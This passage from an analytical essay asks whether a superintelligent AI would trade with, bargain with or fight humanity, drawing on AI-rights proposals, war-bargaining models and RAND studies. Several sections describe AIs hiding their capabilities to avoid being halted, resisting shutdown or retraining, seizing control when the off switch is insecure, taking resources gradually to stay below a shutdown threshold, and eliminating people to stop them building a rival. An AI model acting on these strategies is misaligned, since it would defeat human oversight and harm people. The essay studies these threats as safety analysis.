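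|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3 | 0.9% |

After ten years, people have nine times as much money but can afford less than a hundredth of the land. They could compete for longer by spending more of their income on land. Energy would be less of a problem, because a growing economy can produce more of it.

The calculation treats people as buyers, but many of them already own land. A farmer who owns her field can refuse to sell it, or sell it and become very rich. Her neighbours who rent don't have that protection. Even she may not be safe, because many governments tax land on its value. If the price of her field rose a hundredfold, a 1% tax would cost her as much each year as the field is worth now.

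Voters could change the tax, and Smith trusts governments to do that kind of thing. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion. They also argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would need its citizens less. The disputes over data centres in Texas and the PJM region support Smith for now, since politicians there have sided with people who pay electricity bills, though those people still work and vote.

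*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The objection has some merit for the early stages, when an economy that couldn't feed its electricians and chip technicians would soon have trouble running its data centres.

### Contracts and property for AIs

Some writers think the best way to keep the peace is to give AIs legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's own. An AI that expects this has reason to resist. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

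One model of the problem is a game in which humans and the AI each choose to attack or ignore the other. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A treaty wouldn't help, because a side destroyed in violation of it could not sue to enforce it.

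Courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might provide a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein value each such exchange at 3 for each side, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 exchanges trade has yielded more than the attack would have.

Besides contracts, an AI would need the right to own property, so that nobody could take what it had earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have these rights. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties would work on it.

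The model's result is sensitive to discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and think that adding it would usually just mean more rounds before trade wins. But if each exchange counts 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and trade never becomes worth more than attacking. With their payoffs, the discount must stay below 0.06% per exchange for trade to win. A small chance that trade will end has the same effect as discounting, and an AI that is learning to do without people has good reason to expect it to end. Trade also doesn't rule out conflict, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first and get 1,000 rather than nothing.

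There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, neither side could replace the other with something cheaper.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, for which a war with people would be risky. They concede that the most powerful AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in destroying them. They add that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be that powerful, because comparative advantage could keep people useful to it. Trade in resources alone would keep the peace only until the AIs had bought the resources they wanted. After that, the rights would protect no one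 unless human labour was still worth something to the AIs.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, holds similar views. In a forum post that links to the paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* and shares its title, Barnett (2024) wrote that an early version of the paper matched many of his own thoughts. He made his own case a few months later in the essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. According to Mohseni, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who care only about what they consume take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with a satiable goal would gain little by hurting them.

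This works if the AI's goal has a limit that it can reach without people's land or energy. An AI with an insatiable goal would still want both. Mohseni also objects that people may want more than consumption. If they want to be able to correct the AI, a well-fed population could still threaten its plans.

In the 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values than about whether everyone accepts the same law. Under a shared law, people could live on retirement income from what they own, even if they had no useful work. Pensioners already live this way among younger and stronger people, who seldom rob them, partly because the law that protects a pension also protects everyone else's savings.

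The arrangement works only if people own something valuable before their wages fall, and many own very little. It also requires that AIs rely on property law among themselves and can't easily exclude humans from its protection. Human societies have often excluded people in this way. Slave-owning states, for example, strictly enforced contracts between citizens while letting those citizens own other people. Somebody would also have to enforce the law on AIs more capable than any human police force. As Mohseni notes, the enforcer would probably be another AI, so people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

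### Horses

People on both sides of this debate use analogies, one of which is the decline of working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over their work, it had about 3 million. Horses had not become any worse at pulling things, and they presumably still had a comparative advantage in it.

Horses lost out even though food didn't run short. Smith explains that the urban land they used and the time people spent looking after them became more valuable for other purposes. Yudkowsky has this situation in mind, where a worker can still do useful work but not enough to pay for its keep.

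Horses never owned anything and couldn't vote, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. People own nearly everything an AI would need at first, and they would see the danger coming. These differences give people political ways to protect themselves, but they don't show that comparative advantage alone would protect them. The country still has several million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding them and having them around.

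### Ants

In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace disputes the common argument that an AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as working in spaces too small for a hand or carrying out surveillance unnoticed. People don't hire them because nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree on a price with it, but an AI could talk to people.

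Grace is right that the ant analogy exaggerates the barrier to trade. Talking would also prevent some accidental harm, since builders who could warn a colony might give it a week to move. But ants can usually find another patch of ground, while people would have nowhere else to go if an AI's factories overheated the Earth. Being able to talk also doesn't make a worker worth hiring. Even if ants understood contracts, people would hire them only until somebody made a small robot that did the job more cheaply.

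### Colonised peoples

Europeans could talk to the peoples they colonised and often traded with them for generations. In North America, the fur trade depended on Native trappers and their knowledge of the country, so traders had good reason to stay friendly with them. Settlers who came to farm wanted the land instead, which is why Yudkowsky cites the case as a reason not to rely on trade. Where colonisers mainly wanted labour and taxes, as the British did in India, most people stayed where they were, but many still starved while merchants exported grain.

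The case is also a hard test for proposals based on law. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but six years later the US Army drove most of the Cherokee out.

An encounter with AI need not be as bad as colonisation, for several reasons. European diseases killed a large share of the population of the Americas, in many places before settlers had any use for the land. Colonists also needed farmland to grow food, while an AI could put its solar panels in a desert. And colonists arrived with their own ships, guns and governments, whereas an AI would begin as software in a building that people own. The comparison therefore fits best once an AI has its own factories and power plants.

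### Wolves and monkeys

Optimists sometimes argue that in nature and among human groups, powers with conflicting aims usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so there is no reason to expect more disasters than usual.

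The conclusion drawn from how people treat other species depends on which species one counts. People ignore most species because they live in the sea or underground and have nothing people want. Large animals that needed the same land as people did much worse. In the nineteenth century, American hunters killed nearly all of the country's tens of millions of bison, and cattle replaced them on the plains. Many species that people ignored have also disappeared along with their forests.

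Wolves also have limited appetites. A wolf that has eaten enough rodents leaves the next one alone, and the number of wolves doesn't double every year. An AI with an insatiable goal would never have enough. Cooperation in nature can also end when one partner finds a substitute for the other. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved in more than a billion years ago and supply most of these cells with energy. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondrion had done, and then lost the mitochondrion.

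## Whether antagonising humans would be costly

An AI that gains nothing from trading with people might still leave them alone to avoid a fight. Political scientists have modelled this kind of restraint to explain why countries usually avoid war but sometimes fight, and several writers have applied those models to AI.

### Why fighting is wasteful

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree at the outset on whatever division the war ended in. This is true even if the losses are small and the winner thinks victory was worth them. Explaining a war between rational opponents therefore requires explaining what kept them from reaching such an agreement.

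Suppose a group of power stations is worth 100 to people and 100 to an AI. The AI has a 90% chance of winning a war for all of them, and the war would cost the AI 15 and people 10. On average, the AI can expect

0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75

from fighting, and people can expect

0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0.

Any split that gives the AI more than 75 but less than 100 is better than war for both sides. At exactly 75 or 100, one side does only as well as it would by fighting. The range is 25 wide because the two sides together would lose 25 by going to war.

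Suppose the AI is far stronger, with a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would cost each side only 0.1. The AI expects 99.8 from fighting and people still expect nothing. A peaceful split remains possible, but people get at most 0.2 instead of 25. Their maximum share always equals what they would expect to win, before subtracting their own costs, plus what the war would cost the AI. Both amounts shrink towards nothing as the AI's advantage grows. If the two sides were dividing the world's cropland, 0.2% of it would feed about 16 million people at today's yields.

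Fearon finds two good explanations for why rational opponents miss such bargains. They may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its strength and determination that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Fearon is less convinced that wars start because some things can't be divided, since opponents can usually compensate each other in other ways. Electricity and copper are easy to divide anyway.

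### Misjudging the odds

Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that disagreement and mistrust would both be unusually severe between humans and AIs. The argument concerns AIs that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours.

In the first example, suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning but people put its chance at 60%. The AI won't accept less than 75. People expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from fighting, so they won't let the AI have more than 70, and no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its own chance exceeds people's estimate by more than 25 percentage points, which matches the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the second example those losses are only 0.2, so a disagreement of 0.3 percentage points is enough. Disagreement about who would win can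 therefore lead to war more easily when the losses from fighting are small.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. People and AIs have no history of fighting each other, as rival countries often do. Developers can't read an AI's plans from its inner workings, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in new situations. Some human weapons, such as germs and poison gas, may not harm machines. People and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always obey, and so to see no need to bargain with them.

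An AI may also have reason to hide its strength. Mohseni models a situation in which people would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide what they can do, including those that care about people. People then can't learn anything about capability from tests when they need the results to decide whether to halt an AI.

Better information would not always prevent war either. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain was unsure of Hitler's ambitions for much of the 1930s. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly confident that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war partly for that reason. People might likewise fight an AI if they discovered that its goal was insatiable.

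### Promises that a stronger AI could break

Mistrust can cause a war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose the power stations yield 10 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war gets everything still to come. Whoever wins, the AI again loses 15 from fighting and people lose 10. This year each side has an even chance of winning, so people expect 40 from fighting and the AI expects 35. Both would prefer to share the yield equally and get 50 each.

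But suppose that by next year the AI will have a 90% chance of winning. People would then expect 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1 from a war over the remaining 90, so they would be better off not fighting even if the AI kept everything. They therefore cannot rely on its promise to keep sharing. The most it can reliably offer is this year's yield of 10, which is less than the 40 they expect from attacking now. So they attack, although both sides would have preferred equal shares.

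The speed of the change matters. If the AI's chance of winning rose by only four percentage points a year, people would still expect 0.46 × 90 − 10 = 31.4 from fighting next year. The AI could give them this year's yield as well, bringing its offer to 41.4, which is more than they expect from fighting now. The two sides could then keep adjusting the bargain instead of going to war.

Powell traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, and Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve each other. Goldstein compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

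Some agreements would change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI. This makes an off switch much harder to bargain over than a resource such as copper.

### Limiting a war

Opponents who fail to avoid a war may still limit it. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do, so both need a way to guess where the other will stop.

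The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents rely on focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognise. Examples include a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the refusal to use nuclear weapons. These work best when both sides have something similar to protect. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return for AIs sparing theirs. Data centres may also be in human cities, so attacking them could kill many people.

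His remedies address these problems. To reduce disagreement about the odds, people could measure AI capabilities better, study how AI systems reach their decisions, and hold war games. To slow shifts in power, they could cap the growth of AI capabilities and stop AIs from improving other AIs. To create focal points, they could separate civilian AIs from military ones or give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. They could also publish a price list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard.

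Goldstein also suggests making AIs citizens of democracies or helping them build a democratic state, since democracies rarely fight each other. More trade between humans and AIs would give both sides more to lose.

Some of these remedies could backfire. An AI with territory would have something to lose, but it would also have somewhere to build the factories and power plants that would make it independent. Mohseni's result suggests that AIs would hide their capabilities if people used better measurements only to decide which AIs to halt. Mohseni therefore recommends against basing decisions to halt an AI on capability alone.

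### The case for a settlement

Optimists can accept the bargaining model and still think that people and an AI would reach an agreement. The AI could demonstrate its strength so people would not overestimate their chances. The two sides could set up a device that destroys something the AI values if it breaks the deal. Most of the resources in dispute are easy to divide. Goldstein himself notes that most conflicts don't end in war, and that a rising power with a profitable trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms.

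These are good reasons to try negotiating. But an AI may not be able to prove its strength without doing harm or showing humans how to defend against it. Any mechanism for punishing the AI also has to remain beyond its control as it becomes more capable.

A settlement could also be very bad for people. They can't get more than their expected winnings from a war plus the AI's losses from fighting, however much they need. Even at Bangladesh's population density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, humanity would take up about 6.3 million square kilometres, more than 4% of the world's land. That might not be enough to feed everyone, since Bangladesh imports some of its food. A peaceful bargain that left people 0.2% of the land would give most of them nowhere to live.

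### Mohseni's measure of leverage

Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain between humans and AIs with people's lives before AI, whereas most work on such bargaining compares peace with war. If an indifferent AI reaches an agreement with people, they keep some share of the world's resources and help the AI use the rest at full productivity. If it doesn't, the AI has all the resources, but its output falls to the share it can produce without people (its independence).

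Failing to agree also has a cost of conflict, which is what a party loses if it and the other party fail to agree, whether or not there is violence. Mohseni expresses the AI's cost as a share of its full output. The AI prefers a deal only if

share left to people < (1 − independence) + cost of conflict to the AI.

The right-hand side is people's leverage, which has to exceed the share of resources they need to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose they need 5%. In Mohseni's formula, this means AI has made each unit of resources 20 times as productive in human hands. The table gives people's leverage in four cases.

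| AI's independence | No cost of conflict | 3% cost of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 13% |
| 97% | 3% | 6% |

An AI that is 90% independent of people would benefit from leaving them the 5% they need, whether or not they can hurt it. At 97%, it would do better without them, unless they can also inflict losses on it. A 3% loss is enough to make a good bargain possible again.

Damage that matters to the AI today may not matter once its economy has grown. If its output doubled and people could do no more damage than before, the cost of conflict would fall from 3% to 1.5%. Leverage over the 97% independent AI would fall from 6% to 4.5%, which is less than people need. People would keep their leverage over such an AI only if their ability to do damage grew almost as fast as its economy.

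People may also fail to get a good bargain even when one is possible. An AI that bargains hard enough would leave them only what they need to keep working, or what they could keep without a deal if that is more. Mohseni adds that people have leverage only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. If several groups can supply the same part, they undercut each other until none of them gains from the deal. The only people who can run a vital chip factory might therefore live well while everyone else becomes poorer.

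When people have no leverage, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni gives a minimum for the weight the AI must put on human welfare rather than its own goal. With a 5% need, that minimum is about 7% if the AI's capability is 1 in the model's units and about 99% if it is 1,000. The exact percentages depend on those units. The minimum rises because Mohseni assumes that resources become ever more valuable to the AI than to people, and it might not rise if the AI's goal can be fully satisfied. This standard is much stricter than Christiano's slight care, partly because Mohseni requires people to be as well off as before AI, not just alive.

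Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that people will lose their leverage over AI. In his account, a more capable AI is also more independent, bargains harder, can do more harm to people and loses a smaller share of its output in a conflict. These assumptions are plausible, but new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, so the AI might never stop depending on them.

He also concedes that an AI might be able to get what it wants without taking anything people have. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, even if they had no leverage. Svedic and Schmidhuber have something like this in mind when they expect machines to prefer other places. But the concession doesn't cover an AI with an insatiable goal, which would want people's resources too.

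### What people could do to a hostile AI

Strikes and power cuts work only against an AI that still depends on people. Humans would have to destroy or disable an independent AI's equipment to hurt it.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme responses to an AI that has spread around the world. Governments could shut down the internet worldwide, set off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to damage electronics over a wide area, or deploy specialised AI against the hostile one. Vox reports that all three have a mixed chance of success and a significant risk of collateral damage. An AI that expected people to switch it off would probably copy itself to many servers, so stopping it could mean shutting down much of the internet.

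Hospitals, shops and banks rely on the same networks and electronics as the AI would. Suppose shutting these down would do 15 units of harm to the AI and 40 to people. People would have good reason to do this if the AI was about to kill them all, but much less reason if it was taking a few copper mines, and the AI would know that. It could therefore take resources gradually, keeping each loss too small to justify a shutdown. Responding with specialised AI might do less damage, but people would have to be sure that it would stay on their side.

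Retaliation also requires people to know who they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the US government's most senior security officials, and had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. A real government might not be able to tell whether an AI was acting for itself or for another country, and could retaliate against the wrong party.

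### Attacking out of fear

Humans' power to retaliate can also make an AI more dangerous. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers such as Bostrom and Omohundro have concentrated on AIs that pursue an assigned goal in unexpected ways. They have neglected the possibility that an AI might try to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. If an AI did see people this way, attempts to control it could cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

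A model in Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes it possible to calculate when such an attack would be worthwhile. An AI earns one unit of reward at every step while it runs, and cares 1% less about each step than about the one before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. If it cooperates, its expected reward is

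1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25.

The AI can instead take control immediately, which removes the risk permanently. It then earns nothing in the first step but has a secure future worth 99, minus a one-time penalty for taking control. Taking control is worthwhile if that penalty is less than 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 steps' worth of reward. This threshold is very different at other levels of risk.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost at which taking control is worthwhile |
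|---|---|
| 0% | Never worthwhile |
| 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 1% | 48.75 |
| 10% | 89.8 |

The AI in this model fights people only because they might switch it off, not because it wants anything they own. This makes the model a good illustration of Totschnig's fear.

But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, then at a 1% risk per step the AI would need about a 51% chance of success, even with no other penalty for trying, so an AI with an even chance would do better to cooperate.

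Human control therefore gives an AI more reason to rebel if shutdowns are frequent, but makes rebellion less likely to work if the off switch is secure. The most dangerous combination is a serious threat of shutdown and a switch that the AI can easily disable. Totschnig's warning fits that case, but it doesn't show that people would be safer with no control at all, since an AI may have other reasons to take power.

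In Saklakov's model, if an AI would lose nothing by taking control, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. If the AI would lose by fighting, both sides can leave each other alone. This part of the model keeps the AI's incentive fixed. In reality, people who prepared to shut the AI down could raise the risk of shutdown it expects, and so increase its incentive to take control.

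### Could people build a rival?

An AI that is safe from human weapons might still be at risk from human engineers. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than preparing for whatever they might build. He also thinks it would be easier than watching them, because clever people would keep trying to get around the surveillance.

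A commenter replies that an advanced AI society could give every person several superintelligent guards without using much more energy than the person's own body. This is plausible if the guards are efficient. Three guards that each used as little power as a human brain would need 60 watts in total, while a human body uses about 100. Guards running on present hardware would need far more. If each required ten modern processors of 1,000 watts, giving everyone one guard would take 82 terawatts, more than four times all the energy people now use.

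Powell describes a similar choice that countries face: one may go to war because deterring an enemy for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose that killing people would take 15 units of an AI's resources once, and that the AI cares 1% less about each year than about the year before. Guarding them for ever at 0.1 units a year would be equivalent to using 10 units now, so it would let them live. At 0.2 units a year, the equivalent would be 20, and killing them would take fewer resources.

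Soares's argument is therefore strongest soon after a takeover, when guarding people takes a lot of resources and they still have the equipment to build a rival. Christiano expects a powerful AI to be able to make people harmless with very few resources, but even he agrees that a weak one might find it hard to do so without killing them.

Neither side of this exchange considers that an AI could keep people from building a rival for a long time without monitoring everyone. So few companies make and own AI chips that it could do this by controlling chip factories and large data centres. That would still be a clash over computing infrastructure, since the AI might take chips to stop people from using them, even if it had plenty of its own.

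### An AI with a control problem

An AI might also have reason to fear the machines it would need for a takeover. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) models an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it needs one built to gain power to take resources from people.

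That second AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI and have a different goal, so it could take all the resources and leave none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would be in the same position as people deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would leave the power-seeking AI switched off. It would still use research AIs, because they would not be strong enough to take its resources.

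The argument holds only if an AI cannot become more powerful without creating something with a different goal. Gans concedes that the result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. An AI that could make faithful copies of itself might also avoid the problem, since the copies would have the same goal. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon might accept a large risk of losing control of its helpers.

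Gans says a powerless AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade, so people couldn't end up worse off. Even if he is right, people might not be safe, because the AI could still outbid them.

### Does superiority make conflict pointless?

People who expect a superintelligence to ignore us often say it would be too far above us for a conflict to make sense. They are right that it would have little to fear from us. An AI that people can't damage or switch off has no need to attack first, and if it can easily stop them from building a rival, it has no need to kill them to prevent one.

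But the same superiority means an AI would lose less by disregarding what people want. Goldstein says the bargaining model isn't useful for understanding humans who step on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the difference in power grows. Suppose an AI would gain 1 by taking a valley where people live. It would leave the valley alone if the residents could make it lose 15 in return, but would take it if they could make it lose only 0.1, even though they were no longer a threat.

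If a superintelligence has no use for anything people have, they are safer once it is too powerful to fear them. But if it does have a use for something of theirs, they can no longer deter it at that point, and it may take what it wants without anything that looks like a war. Open fighting is more likely earlier, while the AI is strong enough to threaten people but still has reason to fear them.
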